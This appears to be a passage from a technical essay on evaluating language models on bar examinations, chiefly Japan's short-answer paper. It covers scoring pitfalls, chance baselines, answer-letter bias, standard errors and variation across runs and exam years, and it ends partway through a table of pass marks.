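The English paper's title, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, overstates the effect of self-verification. Fine-tuning on whole items raised the few-shot score by 24 points, from 68.3 to 92.3, and self-verification then added 2.4. Before self-verification, the fine-tuned model scored 91, 93 and 93 in its three runs, so two runs had already met the total requirement of 93. With self-verification but no fine-tuning, the model scored 76.3, well short of a pass. Shin later found that self-verification did not help XLaw-JP-27B, which uses a newer base model.

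Human examinees averaged 112.1 points, about 17 more than the model, and 2,958 of the 3,746 people whose papers counted passed this stage, according to the Ministry of Justice's *令和６年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2024). The ministry's report on the final results, *令和６年司法試験の採点結果*, shows that only 1,592 passed the examination as a whole, so nearly half of those who passed the short-answer paper failed overall. Shin acknowledges that the study leaves out the written paper and does not demonstrate qualification-level competence, but "passing the Japanese bar examination" is still a misleading way to describe it.

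This was also probably not the first pass, even on the short-answer paper. Choi and colleagues had already tested models on intact items in 2023. More importantly, *XLaw-JP-27B* cites results reported in 2025 by Legalscape, a Japanese legal-technology company, in which OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 115–118 points, some 20 more than Shin's model. Legalscape did not disclose whether these models could look up legal texts, so they may have had help that Shin's model lacked. But both are reasoning models, a type Shin did not test, and that may also explain their higher scores.

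Shin can fairly claim an early pass by a documented system without access to legal texts. Others can download and check the dataset and code, which is rarely possible with company reports. However, Shin compares only variants of GPT-4.1, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models available at the time would have performed.

Later scores are far above the pass mark. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned 173 points on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 paper. The highest human scores in those years were 166 and 167. Even when scored by official points, the short-answer paper leaves almost no room to measure further progress by the strongest models.

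It remains useful for smaller ones. XLaw-JP-27B, which runs on a single graphics card, scored 129, 120 and 130 on the papers from 2024 to 2026. Unlike a human candidate, it looked up statutes and case summaries and took the most common of four answers to each item. On the 2025 paper, individual runs scored 98 to 113 against a pass mark of 81, but two of the four would have failed because they earned only 18 and 19 points in constitutional law, where the minimum is 20. With voting, the model earned 26 points in that subject.

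### Replies that the program could not read

In JBE-QA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 0.055 with no examples and 0.751 with four. The zero-shot score was low because the model usually added an explanation, against the prompt's instructions, and not because it knew almost no Japanese law.

According to *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese version of the study, Sonnet 4.5 would give its verdict first and then its reasons. A reply might begin with "1", for true, and continue with a sentence about case law. The scoring program accepted only a bare 1 or 0 and recorded anything else as "false". Because of this rule, it marked 97.3% of the model's zero-shot replies "false", including those that opened with a clear verdict of "true".

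The F1 of 0.055 is a poor measure of the model's legal knowledge, because the program could read only about 93 of its replies. The score covers 3,460 statements, of which about 1,650 are true. An F1 of 0.055 means that the program credited the model with recognising about 47 true statements. If all 93 readable replies had been correct verdicts of "true", the F1 would still have been only about 0.11, and even a model with perfect knowledge of Japanese law could not have scored higher with so few readable replies.

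Plain accuracy would also have hidden the problem. Slightly more than half of the statements are false, so recording nearly every reply as "false" gives an accuracy of about 53%, which looks like the result of guessing. Neither accuracy nor F1 measures Sonnet 4.5's legal knowledge well here, and F1 mostly measures how often the model sent a digit with nothing after it.

With four examples in the prompt, all of the model's replies became readable and its F1 rose by almost 0.7. Four true/false statements are very unlikely to have taught it enough law to explain that gain. GPT-5's replies were already readable without the examples, and its score fell from 0.794 to 0.783 when they were added.

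A partial failure is easier to miss because the resulting score looks plausible. Without examples or reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.602, below Llama 3.3's 0.678, but the program could read only 65% of its replies. With examples, it scored 0.799, the highest of any model tested without reasoning. Reasoning appeared to raise Opus 4.1's F1 by 0.212 in the zero-shot test, but by only 0.062 in the four-shot test, where the program could read every reply. Most of the zero-shot gain probably came from better formatting.

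Examples can also reduce the share of readable replies. Without the four examples, all replies from LLM-jp-3.1-13B, an open-weight Japanese model, were readable. With them, the readable share fell to 20% and F1 dropped from 0.582 to 0.244. The model tended to give a verdict and then keep writing about cash and extortion, the subject of the last example.

A more lenient program that read only the first digit of each reply would have recovered many of Sonnet 4.5's answers, but it could also have mistaken the "1." at the start of a numbered list for a verdict. Cao and colleagues published the share of readable replies beside every F1 score, so readers can tell which low scores to distrust.

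Unreadable answers lower scores more on whole items, where a single failure can lose up to four points. Qwen3-Swallow 32B produced no usable answer to 12% of the exam questions in the XLaw-JP-27B tests. Long reasoning helped it on single statements but could use up the permitted length on items with five statements. If it had earned points on the missing answers at the same rate as on the rest, it would have scored about 93 points on the 2026 paper instead of 82, still below the pass mark of 99. Unreadable answers therefore explain part of its low score but probably not why it failed.

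The program also has to follow the official rules on what counts as the same answer. Some 2026 items accept the digits in any order, so a program that only compared strings would mark 53 wrong when the key is 35.

The length limit and the way a model picks its next word can change its score by many points. Qwen3.8-27B, the base model for XLaw-JP-27B, scored 60 on the 2024 paper and 65 on the 2026 paper when it always chose the most likely next token, because it often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. With the developer's recommended sampling settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, it scored 79 and 88. Shin had not yet given the model any legal texts or further training, so these gains of 19 and 23 points came from the settings alone. They are nearly as large as GPT-4.1's gain from fine-tuning on five years of past papers.

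## The random-guess baseline

An examinee who guesses at random will get about half of a set of true/false statements right, and about a quarter of the items on the MBE. The chance level is the average score from random guessing under a given format and marking rule. Two models tested under different formats or marking rules can have the same percentage score but be very different distances above the chance level.

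If an item has *k* options and one correct answer, the chance level is 1/*k*. If the examinee must judge *n* statements true or false and gets credit only when every judgment is correct, the chance level is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>.

Partial credit raises these figures. Under the Japanese rule that Shin describes, an answer with one error loses two points, and an answer with two or more errors scores zero. Someone who flips a coin for each statement of a three-statement, 3-point item has a 1/8 chance of getting all three right, for 3 points, and a 3/8 chance of getting exactly two right, for 1 point. The average is 3 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 0.75 points, or 25% of the available points. On a five-statement, 4-point item, the average is 4 × 1/32 + 2 × 5/32 ≈ 0.44 points, or 11%.

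| Format | Chance of full marks | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| One true/false statement | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| Four options | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| Five options | 1 in 5 | 20% |
| Three statements, eight listed patterns | 1 in 8 | 12.5% |
| Three statements, partial credit (3 points) | 1 in 8 | 25% |
| Five statements, partial credit (4 points) | 1 in 32 | 11% |

For a paper that mixes formats, the chance level is the average of its items' chance levels, weighted by points. On Japan's 2026 constitutional-law paper, a guesser would average 7.5 points on the ten items with partial credit, 2 on the eight with listed patterns and 0.8 on the two with five options, for a total of 10.3 out of 50, or about 21%. A guesser's score would typically vary by about four points either way, and would reach the subject minimum of 20 only about 1% of the time. The base GPT-4.1 scored 8 points on the 2024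 paper, which is slightly below the chance level if that paper had a similar mix.

Shin argues that nobody could plausibly guess a string such as 11221. That is true for full marks on a five-statement item, but answers in other formats on the same exam paper are much easier to guess.

### Correcting for guessing

A simple formula puts scores from different formats on one scale. Suppose an examinee knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With a chance level of *c*, the expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives

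*k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

After correction for chance, a score at the chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. GPT-3.5's 50.3% on the four-option MBE becomes (0.503 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.34. A model that judged 66.7% of true/false statements correctly would get (0.667 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.33. The raw scores differ by 16 points, but the corrected scores are almost equal.

The correction is most useful for low scores that still seem to show some knowledge. *XLaw-JP-27B* also reports results on Japan's patent attorney examination, which has five options per item. With retrieval and voting, the model answered 62 of 120 items correctly, or 0.40 after correction. On the 40 items about patents and utility models, it got 12 right (30%, or 0.125 after correction). Someone guessing on all 40 would do at least as well about 9% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model knows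 any patent law.

### When random guessing is the wrong floor

An examinee who knows nothing doesn't have to guess at random, and giving the same answer every time can score better. In JBE-QA, the set of single Japanese statements, 47.6% are true. Someone who answers "true" with probability *q*, without reading the statements, gets an expected F1 of about

F1 = 2 × 0.476*q* / (0.476 + *q*),

which rises with *q*. Flipping a coin gives 0.488, the figure that Cao and colleagues use as their random baseline. Answering "true" every time gives 0.645.

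Ten of the 26 models had F1 scores below 0.645 when given no examples. Four were Claude configurations whose replies the scoring program often could not read. The other six, including Gemma 3 12B (0.637) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.632), almost always replied in the required form but still scored lower than a program that always prints "1".

A model with a low F1 may still know a good deal of Japanese law. Qwen3.8-27B, tested in *XLaw-JP-27B* without access to legal texts, had an F1 of only 0.634, but its MCC was 0.307. Given the share of true statements, those figures imply that it judged about 65% of all statements correctly. An examinee who recognised one false statement in ten and called everything else true would have a higher F1 but be right only 53% of the time.

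| Behaviour on a set with 47.6% true statements | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.488 | 0 |
| Always answers "false" | 52.4% | 0 | 0 by convention |
| Always answers "true" | 47.6% | 0.645 | 0 by convention |
| Recognises one false statement in ten, calls the rest true | 53% | 0.669 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B without legal texts | about 65% | 0.634 | 0.307 |

F1 alone cannot show whether a model has any legal knowledge, because a middling score can come from that knowledge or from a tendency to answer "true". Accuracy has the same problem to a much smaller degree. Its baseline on this set is 52.4%, the score for always answering "false", rather than 50%.

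Multiple-choice exams have a similar weakness if some letters are correct more often than others. When each letter is correct equally often, always choosing C scores 25%, the same as guessing. If C is the answer to 60 items out of 200, that strategy scores 30%. This matters most for practice questions written by a language model. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested made D the correct answer too rarely, and that Llama models favoured A in two of the three tasks. Removing the letters did not help, because the correct answers shifted further towards the first position.

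Models also favour certain letters. Fernandes and colleagues compared how often each letter appeared in a model's answers and in the MBE key. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose both C and D too often. Llama 2's preference nearly disappeared after training on 75 to 125 items per subject. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a balanced spread of letters doesn't mean the answers are right.

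Accuracy alone can hide a preference for one answer letter. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, a system answered 84% of 50 test questions correctly, an unremarkable score. But it had chosen D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B 8 times each, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly across the four letters. The developers then asked each question three times, with the option texts moved to different letters, and took the majority answer. Accuracy on a separate development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers had changed. The letter counts are therefore stronger evidence that the system favored D than the higher score is that the new method corrected it.

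Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, four times, putting every correct answer at A in the first run, then at B, C and D in the others. They then took the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the difference was 56.9 points with five worked examples in the prompt and 15.3 without them. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, it was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt.

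Letter bias may be a bigger problem for bar examinations outside the English-speaking world. When the models were told to think step by step, Qwen3-30B had a gap of 3.4 points in English and 27.5 in Japanese, while GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English, 6.0 in Japanese and 20.8 in Chinese. Turning on reasoning nearly removed the bias in DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias even without it. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are almost immune, but they tested only these two with reasoning on.

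A model can score below chance if its malformed replies are counted as wrong. The untrained Llama 2 averaged 18.5% on the MBE items, and roughly 43% of its replies were malformed. If all of those were counted as wrong, it was right on about 32% of the rest, somewhat better than guessing.

### Ruling options out

The correction for guessing assumes that an examinee either knows an answer or has no idea, but most examinees often have partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every MBE item and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average without knowing any of the answers. The corrected score would be about 33%, as if this person knew a third of them. A score well above chance shows that the examinee's choices are related to the answer key, which takes some relevant knowledge or some other cue in the wording. It does not show how many of the answers the examinee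 could have given without seeing the options.

The rankings that Bommarito and Katz collected from GPT-3.5 help to distinguish knowing the right answer from eliminating wrong ones. The right answer was in the model's top two choices 71% of the time, so picking randomly between those two would have scored about 35%. The model scored 50.3%, so it must have done more than eliminate bad options. In evidence, the same calculation gives 42%, and the model scored 63%. In criminal law, it gives 31%, and the model scored 35%, so most of its score there could have come from discarding bad options.

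*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly, using questions from 340 law-school examinations at the University of Zurich. In its multiple-choice questions, as in some Japanese ones, the examinee judges several statements and picks the option with the right combination. The researchers shuffled the options to spread the correct answers evenly across the letters, so the chance level for four options is 25% whichever letter a model prefers.

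The experiment used 385 items with five statements each and kept the text and order of the statements fixed. Only the number of options changed, from 4 to 8, 16 and 32, which is every possible combination. The wrong options were chosen at random from the 31 wrong combinations. A model that judged all five statements and then chose the matching option would do equally well in all four versions.

None of the seven models did. The table lists four of them, along with calculated scores for hypothetical examinees who are certain of some statements and guess among the remaining options.

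| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no statement | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Knows one statement of five | 47% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Knows two statements of five | 70% | 47% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |

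The lower chance level explains only part of the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from four options to 16. Its four-option score, corrected for guessing, is 58%. If it had answered 58% of the questions correctly without guessing and chosen at random on the rest, it would have scored about 61% with 16 options, but it scored 45%.

Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to guessing and misleading cues, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may make models look too good. Partial knowledge could also explain much of the drop. An examinee who is sure about one or two statements can often rule out all the wrong options when there are only three. An examinee who knew two statements out of five would have scored higher than every model on the four-option version but lower than every model on the 32-option version. The longer lists may also have sometimes led models to pick the wrong letter after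 judging the statements correctly.

The number of answer options also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were level with four options, but GPT-4.1 was ten points ahead with 32.

Fan and colleagues have since run newer models on a larger set of 16-option items. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. Correcting for the 6.25% chance level gives both models a score of 0.49, compared with 0.34 for GPT-3.5, whose raw score on the MBE was a similar 50.3%. The examinations also differ in law, language and difficulty, so even the corrected figures allow only a rough comparison.

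The format of the Japanese exam also helps a model that sees the whole item. In one test, *XLaw-JP-27B* had the model judge each statement separately, five times, and used a program to combine the verdicts into an answer. The model scored 116 points on the 2026 exam and 120 on the 2024 exam with this method, compared with 130 and 129 with whole items and voting. The paper attributes the difference to constraints between statements that the model can use when it sees the whole item, such as a list of options that allows only certain pairs. Some of the 9 to 14 extra points probably come from the format, and would not carry over to questions about a single legal proposition.

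## Subject scores and small samples

Researchers often use subject scores on bar examinations to judge which areas of law a model knows well. But a subject may have only 20 items, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change its score a lot. The 2023 study by Choi and colleagues shows this well because it gives separate scores for three models, three subjects and five years.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 on Japan's short-answer papers from 2019 to 2023. Each paper had 20 items in constitutional law, 36 or 37 in civil law and 20 in criminal law. The team gave the models whole items, after five solved examples from the 2018 paper. GPT-4 scored roughly 30–40%, far below the average of about 70% for successful candidates, and the other two did no better than random guessing.

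The table's figures come from the paper's bar chart, with the bars read in the order constitutional, civil, criminal. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted average of the five years.

| Subject | Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | GPT-4 | 46 | 46 | 44 | 40 | 28 | 41 |
| | ChatGPT | 18 | 26 | 16 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
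| | GPT-3 | 18 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Civil | GPT-4 | 54 | 36 | 32 | 49 | 32 | 41 |
| | ChatGPT | 17 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| | GPT-3 | 18 | 13 | 37 | 24 | 16 | 22 |
| Criminal | GPT-4 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 32 | 41 | 31 |
| | ChatGPT | 12 | 14 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| | GPT-3 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 26 | 15 |

The figures that Choi and colleagues call accuracies are almost certainly shares of points. Accuracy on 20 items would always be a multiple of 5%, but one constitutional-law figure is 46%, which equals 23 of the 50 points. The civil-law figures all match whole numbers of points out of 75, with the decimals dropped from the percentages. The three criminal-law figures for 2023 fit a total of 46 points, not 50, perhaps because the team left out one four-point item.

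*日本の司法試験を題材とした GPTモデルの評価* (チェ, 笠井 and 坂口, 2024), a shorter conference version by the same three researchers, states that GPT-4 had the highest score in every subject in 2023. However, its chart shows GPT-3 ahead in constitutional law, by 30% to 28%. In the full version, they claim only that GPT-4 had the highest average score in every subject over the five years.

In this table, GPT-4's scores seem to rise steadily in criminal law and fall in constitutional law. GPT-4 looks strong on the 2019 civil-law paper but weak on the 2021 paper, on which GPT-3, a much older model, beat it. Before explaining these differences, it helps to know how much the scores would vary by chance alone.

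### The standard error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. This assumption makes the uncertainty in a score easy to calculate, but it is not literally true of a bar examination, whose examiners choose questions to cover a syllabus.

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of that unlimited supply correctly. On one item it scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*, is

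*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Variances of independent items add up, so the total for *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score, *p*. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain *p*.

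| Items, at a score of 35% | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (constitutional or criminal law, one year) | 10.7 points | 14–56% |
| 36 (civil law, one year) | 7.9 points | 19–51% |
| 100 (constitutional or criminal law, five years) | 4.8 points | 26–44% |
| About 380 (everything) | 2.4 points | 30–40% |

An interval from 14% to 56% extends from below chance to above the 40% that Japan requires in each subject. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Pooling five years brings it below 5 points, but averaging over years can hide other problems.

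The difference between two separate scores is less certain than either score alone. Its standard error is √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²), or about 15 points for two 20-item subjects. GPT-4's criminal-law score was 17 points higher on the 2023 exam than on the 2019 exam, and its constitutional-law score was 18 points lower. Each change is about 1.2 standard errors, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

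### An old model beats a new one

In civil law in 2021, GPT-3 scored 37%, GPT-4 32% and ChatGPT 24%. GPT-3 led GPT-4 by 4 points out of 75, or about two items, since most civil-law items carry about 2 points.

The standard error of this gap is about 11 percentage points, twice the gap. The gap is therefore too small to support the conclusion that GPT-3 knew more civil law than GPT-4, or that OpenAI's training had made the newer model worse at the subject. In the other four years, GPT-4 led GPT-3 in civil law by between 16 and 36 points. GPT-3 beat GPT-4 in two of the 15 combinations of subject and year, and the formula predicts about one if the five-year averages are the models' true scores.

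GPT-3's 37% is surprisingly high for a model that otherwise scored close to chance, but it is less remarkable as one of the table's 30 scores from models near chance. A model with a true score of 20% would do this well on 36 items only about once in 100 attempts. Among 30 such scores, however, the chance of at least one result that unlikely is roughly one in four.

When researchers make many comparisons, some gaps will look significant by chance, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. Comparing three models in pairs across 15 combinations of subject and year gives 45 comparisons. If all three models were equally good and a researcher called a gap "significant" whenever chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, two or three of the 45 gaps would be expected to appear significant. The comparisons are not quite independent, but if they were, the probability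 of at least one false alarm would be about 90%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 of them, a gap has to exceed about 3.3 standard errors. Only two gaps do, GPT-4's leads over ChatGPT and over GPT-3 in civil law in 2019. (Software can do this automatically. *evalci* (2026) describes a small Python library that takes a table of scores for each item and returns corrected comparisons between many models.)

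The correction can be too strict if it leads people to ignore the overall pattern. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT in 14 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other. Over all five papers, GPT-4 earned about 38% of the points, ChatGPT 20% and GPT-3 19%. With about 380 items per model, GPT-4's lead is more than five standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each won five combinations and tied in the other five, so these results show almost no difference between them.

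GPT-4's 15 scores range from 24% to 54%, a spread of 30 points. If its true score had been 38% in every subject and every year, chance alone would have produced an average spread of about 35 points. GPT-4 may well have had stronger and weaker subjects, but the spread of its scores is not evidence of them.

Subject scores on the US examination have the same weakness. Bommarito and Katz reported that GPT-3.5 got 63% in evidence and 35% in criminal law, its highest and lowest scores across seven subjects. A 200-question exam has about 28 questions per subject, so each score has a standard error of about 9 points. In a single run, chance alone would produce a gap of about 25 points between the highest and lowest of seven such scores. The model's 28-point gap is therefore weak support for the claim that it is better at questions on evidence than on criminal law.

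### When the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that items are independent, that each is scored as right or wrong, and that the sample is large enough for the average to follow a bell curve. Bar-exam scores often violate at least one of these assumptions.

Independence fails when researchers split items into statements, because a model tends to get statements from the same item right or wrong together. Miller's correction for such groups is

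SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s̄*),

where *s̄* is the average score and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different statements in the same item. If two statements in an item tend to be right or wrong together, their product is usually positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel out and the simple formula returns.

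JBE-QA has 3,464 statements from roughly 700 items. At an accuracy of 70%, the simple formula, which treats the statements as independent, gives a standard error of 0.8 points. If all the statements in an item were always right or wrong together, the dataset would be equivalent to roughly 700 independent questions and the standard error would be 1.7 points. The true standard error is between these two values. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

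Partial credit usually has the opposite effect. On a three-statement, 3-point item, a model that judges each statement correctly 70% of the time, independently, earns 49% of the points on average. Putting 49% into the simple formula gives a standard error about 28% too large, because the formula treats every item as all or nothing. The right calculation uses the actual spread of the item scores:

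SE = √(Σ(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))).

Unequal weights have a small opposite effect. Ten 3-point items and ten 2-point items, the mix in Japan's 2026 constitutional-law paper, are about as informative as 19 equally weighted items. The intervals above are therefore probably a little too wide for GPT-4's constitutional-law scores, and about right for civil law, where most items carry the same weight.

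Another way to handle points is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original exam, with repeats, and recalculates the score each time. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports bootstrap intervals from 10,000 draws. Fine-tuning raised the model's voted score on the 2026 exam by 12 points out of 175, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 26, so the result was still compatible with no improvement.

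Scores near 0% or 100% cause a different problem. If a model answers all 20 constitutional-law items correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the simple formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%. Nobody should be that certain after 20 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both this failure and intervals that went past 100% in a real test with 20 questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.)

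Bowyer and colleagues also simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the number in one Japanese subject pooled over five years, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often on smaller tests, as did bootstrap intervals. Miller's correction for groups did not give reliable intervals in small samples either.

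For right-or-wrong items they recommend the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is now the measured score and *z* is 1.96 for 95%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For seven out of 20, it runs from 18% to 57%, not far from the 14–56% of the simple formula. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely works about as well.

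The choice of formula matters little for GPT-4's scores in 2023, which were mostly between 25% and 55%. It matters much more for current models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which lost only 2 of 175 points on the 2024 paper. The simple formula would make that result look far more precise than it is.

### Other questions and other runs

A model's score can vary with the choice of exam questions, and the model can also answer the same question differently on another run. Repeating the same exam measures only the variation between runs.

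Miller separates the two sources. Let *V<sub>q</sub>* be the variance between questions in how often the model gets them right, and *V<sub>r</sub>* the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. If the model answers each question *K* times and the researcher averages the results,

SE² = (*V<sub>q</sub>* + *V<sub>r</sub>*/*K*) / *n*.

More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so *V<sub>q</sub>* is 1/12 and *V<sub>r</sub>* is 1/6. Two runs cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For a 20-item subject, the standard error would fall from 11 points to about 6.5 at best.

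In Shin's tests on the Japanese exam, the best version of GPT-4.1 earned between 94 and 96 points in three runs, but the simple formula puts the uncertainty from the choice of questions at up to about 10 points out of 175. The narrow range shows that the model would probably score about the same if it sat the 2024 paper again, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would pass an equally difficult paper with different questions.

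XLaw-JP-27B varies more from run to run. Its four runs on a paper differ by 10 to 16 points, which suggests a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 5 to 8 points. The choice of questions probably adds a similar amount of variation, so a score from a single run on a single paper includes error from both sources.

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate run-to-run variation in practice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 legal questions to three models 20 times each, at temperature zero and with identical wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied across runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 50.4%. One possible cause is that servers add up long lists of decimal numbers in varying orders, which creates tiny rounding differences that can change the answer when two options are nearly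 tied.

These rates are probably much higher than they would be on a bar exam, where examiners try to avoid such open questions. The researchers took the questions from US appeals cases that judges had decided two to one, and asked only which side should win. The models agreed with the courts about half the time. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the same arguments differently. Still, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found considerable gaps between the best and worst accuracy of repeated runs at temperature zero for every model it covers, so the problem is not limited to hard appeals.

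A model's score is still uncertain even if its answers are the same on every run. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between runs has become variation between questions, which more runs cannot average out. In one of Miller's examples, this change triples the minimum variance, and Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores look steadier.

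### Differences that hold up

GPT-4's weakest subject in the Choi study was criminal law, where it scored 31% over five years, compared with 41% in each of the other two subjects. With 100 criminal-law items, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. ChatGPT and GPT-3 were also weakest in criminal law, which makes a real difference more plausible. But both models scored close to chance, and guessing yields lower scores on items that require five separate judgments than on items with five options. The exam's format could therefore explain their low criminal-law scores without any difference in legal knowledge.

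Choi and colleagues also sorted the items by the kind of knowledge they required. In theory items, the examinee judges whether one argument responds to another. Examinees can solve many of them by logic, without having memorised the law. Statute items require knowledge of the text of the codes, and case-law items require knowledge of court decisions.

| Kind of item | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
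| Theory | 46% | 23% | 26% |
| Statute | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Case law | 35% | 19% | 15% |

They concluded that GPT-4 did worse the more legal knowledge an item required, and that ignorance of Japanese law, especially case law, explained most of the gap between its Japanese and US results. That is reasonable, but these figures are not strong evidence for it. Even if each kind of knowledge made up a third of the items, the 11-point gap between theory and case law would be less than two standard errors. The paper's civil-law items also test statutes and cases, while its criminal-law items test cases and theory, so a difference between subjects could look like a difference between kinds of knowledge.

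A separate experiment gives better support for part of the explanation. The team cut about 3,000 sentences from the three legal codes in half and asked the models to complete them. On BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-4 averaged about 79 out of 100, ChatGPT 71 and GPT-3 53. With this many sentences, the ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 had evidently learned a good deal of statutory text, although the experiment did not test case law.

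The measure is too crude to show whether a completion is legally right. For a provision under which a minor's act "can be rescinded", GPT-4 wrote that the act "is void". This is a serious legal error because a voidable act remains valid until someone rescinds it, yet the completion scored 0.86. A correct paraphrase of another provision on minors scored only 0.78.

Larger samples reveal some real subject differences. With four examples in the prompt, all 26 models that Cao and colleagues tested had their highest F1 in constitutional law. GPT-5 scored 0.846 in constitutional law and 0.767 in civil law. With 655 constitutional and 1,998 civil statements, chance is unlikely to explain this gap, even after some allowance for grouping. GPT-4.1's gap of 0.029 is much less certain. The agreement of 26 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same statements and F1 can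 differ between subjects when one has a larger share of true statements.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Taiwan's examinations. On four-option items, nearly all their models did best on constitutional law and on items without a subject label.

On whole Japanese items, the clearest subject difference is in XLaw-JP-27B's scores, which were 38 percentage points higher in civil law than in constitutional law. That gap is about four standard errors, large enough to remain significant after a correction for comparing three subjects. It applies to that system, with the particular set of legal texts it consults. GPT-4, by contrast, earned as large a share of the points in constitutional law as in civil law over five years.

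GPT-4.1 averaged 8 points in constitutional law in Shin's study. The older GPT-4, given the same number of worked examples, earned between 14 and 23 of the 50 points in each of the five years. This also strengthens the suspicion that a formatting or scoring fault caused GPT-4.1's low average, although a hard set of 20 items could account for some of the difference.

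## Why averages across years can mislead

Researchers often pool several years of exam papers to get a smaller standard error. But a candidate passes or fails a single sitting, based on that year's questions, pass mark and law. An average across years can hide changes in all three.

### Japan's moving pass mark

The table gives the Ministry of Justice's figures for Japan's short-answer paper from 2018 to 2026. The last column is the pass rate among examinees whose papers were marked.

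| Year | Pass mark (of 175) | Average total | Constitutional average (of 50) | Civil average (of 75) | Criminal average (of 50) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 108 | 116.8 | 33.2 | 47.8 | 35.9 | 71% |
| 2019 | 108 | 119.3 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 74% |
| 2020 | 93 | 109.1 | 35.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 76% |
| 2021 | 99 | 117.3 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 34.3 | 79% |
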